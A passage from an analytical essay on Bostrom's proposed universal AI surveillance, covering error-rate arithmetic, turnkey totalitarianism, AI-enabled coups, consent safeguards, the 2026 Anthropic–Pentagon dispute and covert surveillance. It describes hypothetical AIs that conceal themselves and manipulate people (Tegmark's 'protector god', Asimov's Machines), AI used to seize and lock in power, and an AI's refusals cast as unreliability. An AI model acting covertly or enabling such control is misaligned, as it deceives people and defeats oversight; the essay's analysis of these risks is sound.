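| One every 100 days | 80 million | 1.7 million |
| One every 10,000 days | 800,000 | 16,700 |

If a shift cost US$100, the reviewing officers in the bottom row would cost about eight cents a year for each person they watched over. In the top row they would cost about US$760 per person a year, over five times the whole budget.

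Recognizing a real attack would be harder than paying for the system. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that each of them attempts mass destruction once a year. That makes 8,000 attempts a year, or about 22 a day. Even with the best false-alarm rate in the table, only about one alarm in 36,500 would be real. An officer who reviewed 48 feeds a shift would see a real attack about once in 760 shifts, or more than three years of work, and would have to recognize it after tens of thousands of false alarms from people cooking, mending things and doing chemistry homework.

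An alarm would also be very weak evidence against the person who set it off. Bostrom mentions that frightened states might lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In this example, the chance based on an alarm alone is about 0.003 per cent. The officer's review would have to raise it several hundredfold to meet even that harsh standard.

### Missed attacks

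The system would have to catch almost every attempt, and the acceptable miss rate depends on how much damage one attacker can do. With 8,000 attempts a year, a miss rate of 0.1 per cent lets eight through. If each destroys a city of five million people, 40 million people die. Civilization could survive such a year, but thirty of them would reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. If a single attacker can end civilization, the same miss rate is almost certainly fatal.

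If each of *N* attempts has an independent chance *m* of getting past the system and succeeding, the chance of a year without a successful attack is (1 − *m*)ᴺ. For 8,000 attempts this gives:

| Miss rate | Expected successes a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 8 | 0.03 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.8 | 45 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 0.08 | 92 per cent |
| 0.0001 per cent | 0.008 | 99.2 per cent |

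For a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without a successful attack, the miss rate has to be about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, the chance of getting through a century is only about 37 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a miss rate of roughly 1.3 in 100 million.

An attack succeeds if the software overlooks it, the officer dismisses the alarm or the drone arrives late, so these rates are limits on all three failures combined. It's hard to think of any task involving judgment that people perform with only one error in a million, and the officer's task is unusually monotonous.

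The system would miss fewer attacks if two separate programs watched every feed and either could raise an alarm. If each program misses one attack in a thousand and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in a million, while false alarms at most double. This estimate is optimistic because in practice their mistakes would be related. For example, an attacker who hides his hands under a table hides them from both programs. Attackers could also learn from one another, so a trick that worked once would soon work many more times.

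The number of attempts may be much lower than 8,000. If only 80 of the people who want to destroy civilization are able to try, a miss rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 is enough for a 99 per cent chance of a safe year. With a good interception system in place, halving the number of attempts would roughly halve the number that get through. Deradicalization and screening, which reduce the apocalyptic residual, would therefore be far more useful alongside the tag than on their own.

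### What AI surveillance can already do

The best public error rates come from facial recognition, a simpler task than recognizing an attack. London's Metropolitan Police use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. The force counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces in its 2025 report, a rate of 0.0003 per cent, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts for a year in which more than three million faces passed the cameras, and credits the technology with more than 2,100 arrests overall.

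Officers review every alert, so the errors have had mild consequences. According to Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, officers didn't stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Eight of the ten were from black ethnic backgrounds. The BBC reports that the police responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But a worldwide system with the same imbalance would cause millions of interruptions, which would fall disproportionately on black people.

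Smaller deployments had similar false-alert rates. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned 470,000 people and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. The campaign group Big Brother Watch publicized the result in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) and called the figures laughable. The software was about as good at ignoring innocent people there as it was elsewhere in London. The share of alerts that were false was 100% because the cameras didn't pick out anyone the police were looking for, and a system that searched for would-be mass murderers would also find no one nearly all the time.

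Even with only one error in 300,000 judgments, a tag system would produce many false alarms, because it would judge each person thousands of times a day. If software made a judgment every ten seconds of a sixteen-hour waking day, it would make 5,760 per person. At that error rate, the average wearer would have a false alarm every 52 days. The world would produce about 154 million a day, and reviewing each day's alarms would take 3.2 million shifts. To reach the earlier example's rate of one false alarm per 10,000 days, the software could make only one error in about 58 million judgments. That is nearly 200 times better than London's face-matching cameras, and the software's task would be harder.

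The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists true and false alerts for each London deployment, but not the wanted people who walked past unrecognized. Cameras in Ilford on 6 January scanned an estimated 18,285 faces against a watchlist of 16,843 people. All 12 alerts were correct, but the figures don't show whether 12 people on the list passed by or 30. The police can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but they will then miss more of the people they want. The freedom tag would need very few errors of both kinds, so it couldn't reduce false alerts by missing more people.

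Recognizing suspicious behaviour is harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as suspicious. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that older video software could detect only the narrow set of objects it was trained on, and often did so poorly. He expects the advances behind large language models to make such software much more capable. Software can already search large amounts of video for, say, a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case, which is very useful to an investigator who knows what to look for. But to detect an unfamiliar weapon in advance, the software has to infer what a person is trying to do.

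China has gone furthest in building the infrastructure. Liyanage (2024), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, puts the number of security cameras there at over 500 million, roughly one for every three people, and describes AI as the way to monitor them all. Some of Huawei's cameras can flag behaviour as suspicious and send an alarm, which is the tag's basic function. Her account of the technology relies heavily on manufacturers' descriptions, so it is better evidence of what these companies sell than of how often their alarms are right.

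Analysing communications on this scale has become a practical concern. In March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the American Department of War, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) proposed tracking the use of AI to collect, analyse or de-anonymize people's data on a mass scale as a risk, as developers do with cyberattacks and bioweapons. This suggests that informed people take the capability seriously, but it doesn't show how accurate the analysis would be. Software that searched conversations for plots would have to distinguish a threat from a joke, a film script or a biology lecture, and real plotters would be careful to say little that it could detect.

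The present evidence therefore supports part of Bostrom's optimism. Sensors are cheap, software can examine enormous amounts of footage, and false-alert rates on a narrow task are already low. These results do not come close to demonstrating a miss rate of one in a million on an attack that nobody has seen before. It is also unclear how anyone could demonstrate such a rate, since a test would need millions of realistic attempts.

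### States that refuse to take part

Bostrom thinks every state would have to take part, because one unwatched country could expose everyone else to a pathogen. A state that refused, even to protect its citizens' freedom, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even if its government is admirable in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He would let a state forgo surveillance if it had another mechanism that prevented malicious use with virtually perfect reliability.

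He is so strict because even a small exemption could let too many attacks through. Suppose that unmonitored people are as likely as anyone else to attempt an attack, and that their attempts succeed. A country with 8 million people has a thousandth of the world's population, so leaving it out would mean missing 0.1 per cent of attacks. To miss no more than 1.3 attacks in a million, the system could leave out only about 10,000 people worldwide, and it would have to catch every attacker among the rest. Exempting soldiers, diplomats or intelligence officers would exceed that limit many times over. Attackers could also move to the unmonitored country, which would make its share of the danger much larger than its share of the population.

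This conclusion depends on the weapon. A bomb made in a country that refused surveillance still has to reach its target. Neighbouring countries could search travellers and cargo at the border, and would have a fair chance of limiting the damage to the country that refused. A pathogen crosses borders inside people who feel well, so almost any gap in coverage puts every country at risk.

Bostrom expects voluntary cooperation to be slow. Governments have to explain the plan, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. International cooperation has a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone-destroying chemicals, but efforts against global warming have been much less successful. Universal surveillance would require more from governments and citizens than either of these.

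Bostrom therefore considers compulsion. A world institution could require every state to do its part. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would also suffice, even if its means weren't fully legitimate. Imposing the scheme might be faster than negotiating it, but Bostrom points out that a state with that much power would already amount to a weak form of global governance. No state has that much power today. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and trying to force tags on one of them could start a war that would itself devastate civilization.

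## Turnkey totalitarianism and the risk of building the system

Police who could intercept almost every attempt at mass destruction could also intercept almost every strike, leak or conspiracy against a bad government. This danger is usually called turnkey totalitarianism, because whoever gains control of a surveillance system that nobody yet uses to oppress people could immediately use it that way. The word "turnkey" comes from construction, where it describes a building so complete that the buyer only has to unlock the door.

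### Where the idea comes from

The phrase goes back at least to 2012, when the journalist James Bamford wrote in *Wired* about a $2 billion data centre that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, was building in Utah. He reported that it would store everything from private emails to parking receipts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, quoted Bamford's interview with a former NSA official, who held his thumb and forefinger close together and said the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state" (EFF 2012). The Scott Horton Show's *James Bamford* (2012) identifies the official as the whistleblower William Binney.

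Julian Sanchez argued that a surveillance system can be dangerous even if nobody has abused it. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in June 2013 to oppose the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, but his argument applies much more widely. He imagines that the law requires a camera in every home, that the police may switch one on only with a warrant, and that they obey this rule scrupulously for many years. Sanchez thinks the cameras would still be dangerous, because they would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to any later official who acted from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in his own judgment. Salon reprinted the passage under the headline *Turnkey totalitarianism*, although Sanchez hadn't used the phrase himself.

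His *Architecture Matters*, published in Cato Unbound three years earlier, explains why the hardware matters. It compares two societies where police must complete the same legal process before using cameras to watch someone at home. In the first, they must then install the cameras, while in the second they activate cameras that are already there. Adding a target takes almost no resources in the second society, but in the first it takes a break-in, some equipment and several people's time, which limits surveillance even when judges don't.

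Sanchez uses the telephone company Sprint to show how behaviour changes when surveillance takes less work. Sprint gave American police a web page for requesting customers' locations. A Sprint executive said that the page had received more than 8 million requests after about a year, and that his staff could never have handled so many by hand. The figure counts requests, so it doesn't mean that the police tracked 8 million customers. But the executive's account suggests that requests had previously been limited largely by the labour needed to handle them.

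Bostrom quotes Sanchez's home-camera passage in his discussion of the freedom tag and accepts its conclusion. He writes that developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means "incurring a risk", even if its builders never intend anyone to turn the key.

Most democracies have kept an army for generations without a coup, though an army is arguably much more dangerous than a preventive policing system. This counts against the view that such power is inevitably abused. But an army consists of people who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, and a network of sensors, software and drones would need far fewer people to run it.

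### Capture, widening and permanence

The general worry is that a new ruler may capture the system, officials may gradually widen its purpose, and either kind of misuse may become permanent. It helps to consider these dangers separately because a safeguard against one can be useless against another. For example, requiring five institutions to approve every use may stop a usurper, but it won't stop a change of purpose that all five support.

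The Netherlands is a grim example of capture. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept unusually complete population registers, which recorded each resident's address and religion for ordinary administrative reasons. Germany defeated the country within five days of invading in May 1940, and the occupiers took over the registers almost intact. In 1941 they ordered Jews to register separately, and the existing records made it hard to evade the order or live under a false name. A Dutch official in charge of the registers also developed an identity card that was very difficult to forge. The Germans and their helpers murdered roughly three-quarters of the country's about 140,000 Jews, a much higher share than in Belgium or France.

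The registers weren't the only reason for that difference. The Germans ran the Netherlands through a civilian administration headed by committed Nazis, Dutch police took part in the arrests, and the flat, crowded country had few places to hide. But the case still shows that good laws and decent officials protect people only while they remain in place. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed some of its cards, but video copied across several data centres would be much harder to destroy.

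A surveillance system's purposes can widen without any change of ruler. American law already allows this with intelligence wiretaps, which investigators obtain to pursue spies and terrorists. As Sanchez points out, the rules let them keep and share evidence of crimes "totally unrelated to intelligence matters". It would seem perverse to make an investigator ignore a murder he happened to overhear. But if freedom tags recorded everyone all day, the officers monitoring them would see nearly every crime, and each proposal to act on one more offence would sound as reasonable as acting on the murder.

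Governments can also describe political control as security. In 2010 the United Arab Emirates, citing national security, threatened to restrict BlackBerry phones unless the manufacturer gave the authorities easier access to encrypted messages. A few weeks earlier it had arrested an 18-year-old who used the phone's messaging service to plan a protest about petrol prices. Sanchez adds that serious terrorists could have switched to free encryption software, so the measure would mainly have exposed ordinary users.

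Bostrom expects that society may drift towards total transparency without any plan. Advertisers want data, shops want to charge different customers different prices, the public wants to stop child abuse, and authoritarian regimes want to suppress opponents. After enough steps driven by such motives, a single "turn of the screw" would complete the High-tech Panopticon. Democratic control does not fully guard against this expansion of surveillance. Bostrom also warns that an intolerant majority could use the system to impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity.

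Whether a tyranny would be permanent depends on whether the things that ended earlier ones could still happen. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and drove out the Khmer Rouge. East Germans could watch West German television, and in 1989 they could leave through Hungary. Spain's dictatorship gave way after Franco died. In other countries, conspirators inside the regime removed the leader. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* that world government and better surveillance would prevent such endings. A world government has no foreign enemies to invade it and no freer neighbour for its citizens to envy, and a regime that hears every conversation can arrest conspirators at their first meeting.

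Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never permit an experiment that revealed a better way to live.

Surveillance run by separate states would be easier to reverse than surveillance under a single government. If a hundred independent states each ran their own tags and one was captured, its neighbours could still intervene, though invading it would be hard if it had nuclear weapons. But Bostrom thinks no state can be allowed to stay outside the scheme if the biological vulnerability is severe. That requirement pushes towards a global authority, under which a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

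Nobody has observed a permanent tyranny, so the claim that one is possible rests on reasoning about how a regime could keep power indefinitely. Nazi rule lasted 12 years and Soviet rule about 74. North Korea's ruling family has held power for more than 75 years using much less advanced technology than the freedom tag, which shows that comprehensive control can at least outlast the people who set it up.

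### When officials can't refuse

A tyrant has always needed many people to carry out his orders, and their refusal has sometimes been decisive. According to Bostrom, the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". They also controlled the defence ministry and the secret police. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers and special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

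In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI to do the work for which it would otherwise need soldiers, police and officials. A freedom tag system would make such a coup easier by reducing the number of people whose cooperation the group needs. At the lowest false-alarm rate considered earlier, staffing the monitoring stations for the entire world would take about 16,700 shifts a day, or some 23,400 officers working five-day weeks. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million.

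The accuracy that would make the system affordable would also make it easier to capture, because a usurper might have to win over, threaten or replace only a few thousand people. That number could fall to zero if AI also took over the officers' work, and drones could replace the response units. The estimate of a few thousand leaves out the engineers who maintain the network. They could sabotage it, though the tags would monitor them too.

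AI could also make misrule last, even to the point of lock-in, where it becomes practically impossible to reverse. Human enforcers age, lose faith in the regime and quarrel over who should succeed the leader, but software could keep enforcing the same instructions for as long as someone maintained it, and it might be able to maintain itself.

In a footnote, Bostrom considers an extreme version in which leaders are willing to kill a large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but a centralized AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. But he adds that such leaders would also have less reason to kill anyone, because the police would keep them safe anyway and a small fraction of an automated economy's wealth would give everyone a high standard of living.

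This is only partly comforting. A ruler could be merciful with little sacrifice, but one who didn't need people's labour, taxes or consent would also lose his practical reasons for keeping them healthy, educated or free. Their welfare would depend on his character and on the instructions he gave the machines.

AI could in principle make a coup harder instead. Developers could train the software to refuse plainly illegal orders that a conscript might obey out of fear for his family. But somebody has to decide what counts as illegal and prevent the next ruler from retraining the software, so this safeguard depends on who controls the developer.

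### The case for building early

Anyone who fears these outcomes might prefer to wait to build the system until a particular black ball comes into view. Bostrom objects that the system would take years to build and the warning may be far shorter. He adds that the usable warning time could even be negative, because leaders may deny a danger until it's too late to act, or may be unable to explain it publicly without creating an information hazard.

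The argument is valid, but a finished system would help least when the warning is shortest. Suppose a blogger publishes a recipe for mass destruction this morning. Somebody has to notice the post, recognize that the recipe works, program the monitoring software to detect the preparations, and check that the new instructions don't flag ordinary kitchens. If that takes two days and the first reader needs only one to carry out the recipe, the system fails even though it was already built. Building early helps most when the warning is long enough to update the software but too short to build the network. Nobody knows how many black balls would come with a warning of that length.

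Bostrom has four replies to the worry that an early system would invite tyranny. Its builders could keep it on standby, and they could require several independent parties to approve its operation. A system built this way could pre-empt a more dangerous project begun in a crisis. If some added risk of tyranny remained, it might be worth accepting.

### Standby mode

In standby mode, a state would build the capacity for intrusive surveillance and interception but at first use it far less than fully. People would keep most of their privacy in normal times, though Bostrom admits that they would still face some of the drawbacks, especially a higher risk of oppression. Sanchez's cameras are already a standby system, and he argues that years of restraint don't make them safe.

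A system that must miss no more than about one attack in a million also can't, in practice, be left unused until it's needed. Its software has to learn what billions of people normally do with their hands, its officers need practice, and its engineers have to find the places where the signal fails. All this requires watching real people, so a state that seldom uses the system has less reason to trust it in an emergency.

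A weaker kind of standby would be much safer. Governments could manufacture the tags and leave them in storage, so that a usurper would have to distribute them and persuade or force people to put them on. Handing out 8 billion tags in a month would mean about 267 million a day, which would be impossible to do quietly and would give people time to resist. It would also be far too slow if an honest government had only hours of warning. Since any such delay affects both, the designers have to choose between obstructing a usurper and being able to respond to a sudden threat.

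### Permission from several parties

Bostrom's main institutional safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information she legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. Cryptography could enforce some of this. For example, engineers could divide a decryption key among several offices so that none could read the recordings alone.

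The benefit depends heavily on how many parties must agree. Suppose that there are five, that a usurper has a 10 per cent chance of controlling any one of them, and that each honest party has a 95 per cent chance of responding in time to a real emergency. If all these chances are independent, they give:

| Rule | Chance that a usurper can start the system | Chance that it starts in a real emergency |
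|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Any three of the five | 0.9 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

Requiring unanimity protects very well against capture, but it leaves the system switched off in nearly a quarter of emergencies. With a majority rule, the system is switched on in nearly every emergency, though the risk of capture is more than 800 times greater.

The assumption that the five institutions would fail independently is weak. A 1 per cent chance that a coup, an invasion or a dominant party gives one group control of all five would raise the risk under unanimity from 0.001 per cent to about 1 per cent. The Soviet briefcases illustrate this kind of failure, since having three gave no protection once the plotters held them all. Putting the institutions in rival countries would make them more independent, but rivals would also be more likely to veto action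 in each other's emergencies.

Cryptography can't fully solve the problem either. It can keep old recordings unreadable, but a ruler who controls the factories and the police can order everyone to wear a new tag whose keys he alone holds. Bostrom also warns that someone may subvert the project while building it, and that flaws may appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other governments to build copies without the safeguards. He claims only that there "might be no fundamental barrier" to a design that is effective and somewhat resistant to misuse. This discussion assumes that the public knows about the system, and concealing it would raise separate difficulties.

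### A refusal in 2026

A recent American dispute shows what can happen when a company refuses the government's terms. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), directed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March he formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180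 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found it hard to reconcile the alleged danger with Hegseth's proposal, days before he made the designation, to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

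On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the law didn't require the government to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The majority considered it enough that Claude might be unreliable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to block national security work, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

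In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

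None of this establishes that the department was planning mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted to decide for itself how to use a product within the law, and a commander has good reason to avoid software that may refuse commands during an operation. But an AI's ability to refuse, which makes it unreliable to a commander, might also obstruct a coup. A government that buys only models that never refuse will have more dependable tools, which anyone who later takes over that government will inherit.

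The dispute also shows that requiring permission does little to restrain a government that can replace whoever refuses it. Anthropic could withhold only its own model, and its competitor OpenAI signed an agreement with the department. The courts were a stronger check because the government couldn't choose different judges. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports Anthropic's right to refuse, but thinks Congress should set the limits on surveillance so that people's privacy doesn't depend on private negotiations between a company and the military.

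### Pre-empting a worse project

Bostrom also replies that building the system carefully in advance might reduce the total risk of tyranny. If several cities had just been destroyed, frightened voters might accept almost anything, and a government in a hurry would be unlikely to spend years designing safeguards. A system that already existed could make such a rushed programme unnecessary.

Suppose such a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in the next 50 years, and the resulting crash programme would have a 50 per cent chance of producing a tyranny. Waiting then carries a 5 per cent risk of tyranny. The careful project reduces that risk only if its own risk over the same 50 years is below 5 per cent, because it would be in place whether or not the crisis came.

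Building the system early also helps only if its safeguards survive the crisis. A panicking government might keep the cameras and abolish the permissions needed to use them, and the earlier work would then have saved it most of the time needed to build a worse system. The argument for building early is more convincing if the world is drifting into universal surveillance anyway. Designing good protections for the cameras and databases that companies and police forces are already installing would then be valuable, and it wouldn't require anyone to build the rest of the Panopticon.

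### Comparing the two risks

Bostrom's final reply is that a higher risk of tyranny may be worth accepting. Suppose that without the system there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a black ball that the system would have stopped, and that with it there is a 0.2 per cent chance each year that someone uses it to impose tyranny. If these chances stay constant, then over 50 years they come to about 4.9 per cent for the black ball and 9.5 per cent for the tyranny. Nobody has measured either yearly figure, so the example can only illustrate how to weigh the two risks.

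On these numbers, building the system is worthwhile only if devastation is at least 1.95 times as bad as tyranny. The two outcomes affect different numbers of people for different lengths of time, so this condition isn't necessarily met just because most people would rather live under a dictator than die.

One crude way to compare devastation with tyranny is to count lost years of life. If devastation kills 1.2 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, the loss is 48 billion life-years. Suppose tyranny makes each year of life a quarter less valuable for all 8 billion people, equivalent to losing 2 billion life-years annually. Building the system then does more harm than good if the tyranny would last longer than about 12 years. If the black ball would kill everyone alive, that threshold rises to about 82 years.

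Including future generations changes the comparison again. Extinction would destroy all the value of humanity's future, while a permanent tyranny that made life a quarter less valuable would destroy a quarter of it. Extinction would be four times as bad, so building the system would be justified on the assumed probabilities. It would not be justified if the tyranny destroyed more than about 51 per cent of the value of life. A black ball that killed 15 per cent of the population but allowed a full recovery would be far less bad than either permanent tyranny.

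Whether to build the system therefore depends mostly on whether the catastrophe and the tyranny would be permanent, and on how bad life under the tyranny would be. Someone who thinks the risks are extinction without the system and a few decades of harsh government with it should favour building it. If they instead expect a terrible but recoverable pandemic and a regime that never ends, they should oppose it, even if the pandemic is somewhat more likely.

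Tyranny might also arise without the system. If the yearly chance of that is 0.05 per cent, building the system adds only about 7 percentage points to the risk over 50 years, and devastation has to be only 1.45 times as bad as tyranny to justify building it. But the system might also fail to stop some of the black balls in question. If it would stop just 60 per cent of them, and the risk of tyranny is entirely new, devastation has to be about 3.3 times as bad.

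Somebody also has to supply these estimates. Hobson and Corry, whom Ćirković accuses of misunderstanding Bostrom, object that appeals to humanity's survival give more power to those who already have it. Their objection applies uncomfortably well to Bostrom's remarks about a dominant superpower imposing the scheme.

The danger could be real even if the objection holds, and a powerful government can be right about a pathogen. Bostrom could also reply that his argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. But the public still wouldn't know how likely such acts are, and the officials who know most about the danger may have to withhold their evidence because it would help attackers. If officials put the yearly risk of a preventable black ball at 0.1 per cent when it was really 0.02 per cent, devastation would have to be nearly ten times as bad as tyranny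 to justify the system, and citizens would have no way to discover the error.

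## Which parts of the system could be kept secret

Officials who withhold their evidence of a danger are still running a public system, since everybody can see the tags. A government might try to hide much more than the evidence:

- whom it suspects
- its methods of surveillance
- the rules people must obey
- the reason for having the system
- the system's existence

Police forces hide whom they suspect and how they watch those suspects, but the laws they enforce are public. A burglar doesn't know that a detective has tapped his phone, but he can look up the law on burglary and, in most democracies, the law on when detectives may tap phones.

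### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) takes the distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew for private disputes and applies it to governments. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what he said there, faces a shallow secret, and she can ask him about it. If she has no idea that he held a meeting, the secret is deep, and she doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

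In Pozen's account, a secret is deeper when fewer people know it exists, when those people are more alike, when they know less about it and when they find out later. He imagines CIA officers plotting to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers about the plot could change the outcome, because their main job is to enforce the law and they might take their objections to other officials.

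Undercover policing is a shallow secret by these standards. Americans expect their government to use undercover agents against foreign terrorists and to classify the agents' names, and a published executive order sets out the rules for classifying documents. But officials can still keep deeper secrets under published rules. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons in secret, yet hardly anyone could have guessed that this included radiation experiments on people. Whether a secret counts as deep depends partly on how broadly one describes it, and Pozen offers no general rule for choosing the description.

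A government engaged in preventive policing could announce that it uses "all available technical means" against terrorism and then monitor every home. That announcement would reveal the monitoring only as much as declaring war revealed the atomic bomb. Shallow secrecy doesn't guarantee good conduct either. The law professor Condon examines shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal acts by governments.

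### Bostrom's design without the tag

Most of the High-tech Panopticon can't be kept secret at any depth. Eight billion people would know about the cameras because they would be wearing them around their necks. A wearer who gets a call from an officer learns that somebody is watching, and if the officer warns her to stop, she also learns what the authorities forbid. Pozen doubts that even "secret laws" are ever very deep secrets, because a law has no effect unless at least the people who enforce it know what it is.

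The system would also have trouble hiding its methods, though ordinary police hide theirs quite well. At the lowest false-alarm rate considered earlier, officers would review 800,000 innocent feeds a day. If they called one wearer in ten, 80,000 people a day would learn that something they had just done looked like the start of an attack. Many would tell friends or post about it, and an attacker could use the posts to work out what sets off the alarm.

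A public rule with a secret reason is also unstable, because people can guess the reason, as some physicists did in the easy-nukes story. Officials could hide the dangerous procedure in a list of 1,000 forbidden ones, 999 of them harmless. Somebody looking for the weapon would have to try about 500 on average. That might stop a hobbyist, but a well-equipped laboratory could test that many, and the government would have banned 999 harmless activities only to delay the discovery.

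A version that hid its own existence would need a substitute for nearly every part of Bostrom's design:

| Open design | Covert substitute |
|---|---|
| Tag worn by everyone | Phones, street cameras, smart speakers and purchase records |
| Stations full of officers | AI, or staff who believe they are doing another job |
| Call asking for an explanation | Longer observation, or a visitor with a pretext |
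| Warning to stop | A lost parcel, a ruined sample or a failed battery |
| Response unit or drone | Ordinary police acting on an "anonymous tip" |
| Arrest for the real offence | Prosecution for an unrelated one, or a staged accident |

American investigators sometimes hide a secret source by building a second trail of evidence that appears to start somewhere else, a practice called parallel construction. It works because the case looks ordinary to courts and defendants. But the case still involves a defendant, a lawyer and a file, any of which may reveal inconsistencies in the official story.

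Sensors already in place would miss far too many people. By the earlier estimate, the system could leave at most about 10,000 people unwatched, but well over a billion people don't use the internet, more than 100,000 times that limit. Anyone else can leave their phone at home. An open system could treat a missing tag as an alarm, but a covert one can't require people to carry a phone without explaining why.

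Concealment also removes the deterrent effect of surveillance. This matters little for the apocalyptic residual, but Bostrom also expects some attacks from extortionists and people who are merely curious. If visible surveillance would discourage half of all attempts, hiding it would double the number of attempts and roughly double the number that succeeded.

Open police can ask a suspect to explain herself, but covert police have to act on what they have seen, or wait and risk acting too late. With 8,000 real attempts a year and a policy of intervening whenever the chance of an attack reached 1 per cent, covert police would interfere with up to 800,000 people a year, about 792,000 of them innocent. Making a parcel go missing would do most of them little harm, but a staged accident could kill someone who had an innocent explanation, such as making soap, and never had the chance to give it.

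The ordinary police would still get some tips from the public, because neighbours and colleagues could report worrying behaviour. But if the government was also hiding the nature of the danger, people wouldn't know what to look for. The government couldn't ask glaziers to report strange orders for glass and batteries, for example, without revealing to all of them that those materials were important.

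Bostrom's requirement that every state take part is even harder to combine with secrecy. If ten officials in each of the United Nations' 193 member states knew about the system, almost 2,000 people with rival loyalties would share the secret. By Pozen's standard of variety, few groups would be worse at keeping it. So a covert system would in practice have to watch most countries without their governments' consent. If those governments found it, they would see it as espionage, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

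### Protector gods and nannies

In *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about possible futures with advanced AI, the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a watcher that overcomes all these obstacles. His "protector god" is a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that promotes human happiness while letting people feel that they control their own destiny. It hides well enough that many people doubt it exists. A concealed watcher that only prevented mass destruction would have a much narrower task, so it would intervene less often and leave fewer traces.

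Tegmark admits that his protector god lets some preventable suffering happen so that its existence doesn't become too obvious. He compares the god to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know where German submarines will strike but save only some of the ships, because saving them all would reveal that they had broken the cipher.

The number of deaths this would cause depends on the weapon. If each attacker can kill a million people and the watcher lets one attempt in 1,000 succeed to avoid suspicion, 8,000 attempts a year would kill about 8 million people annually. If one attacker can kill everybody, the watcher can't let any attempt succeed and has to find another way to make an unbroken run of failures look natural.

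In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), everyone knows that the Machines manage the world economy, but not that they have begun causing small economic upsets to move their opponents out of influential jobs. The world's chief administrator grows suspicious because he notices minor production errors that such capable machines shouldn't make.

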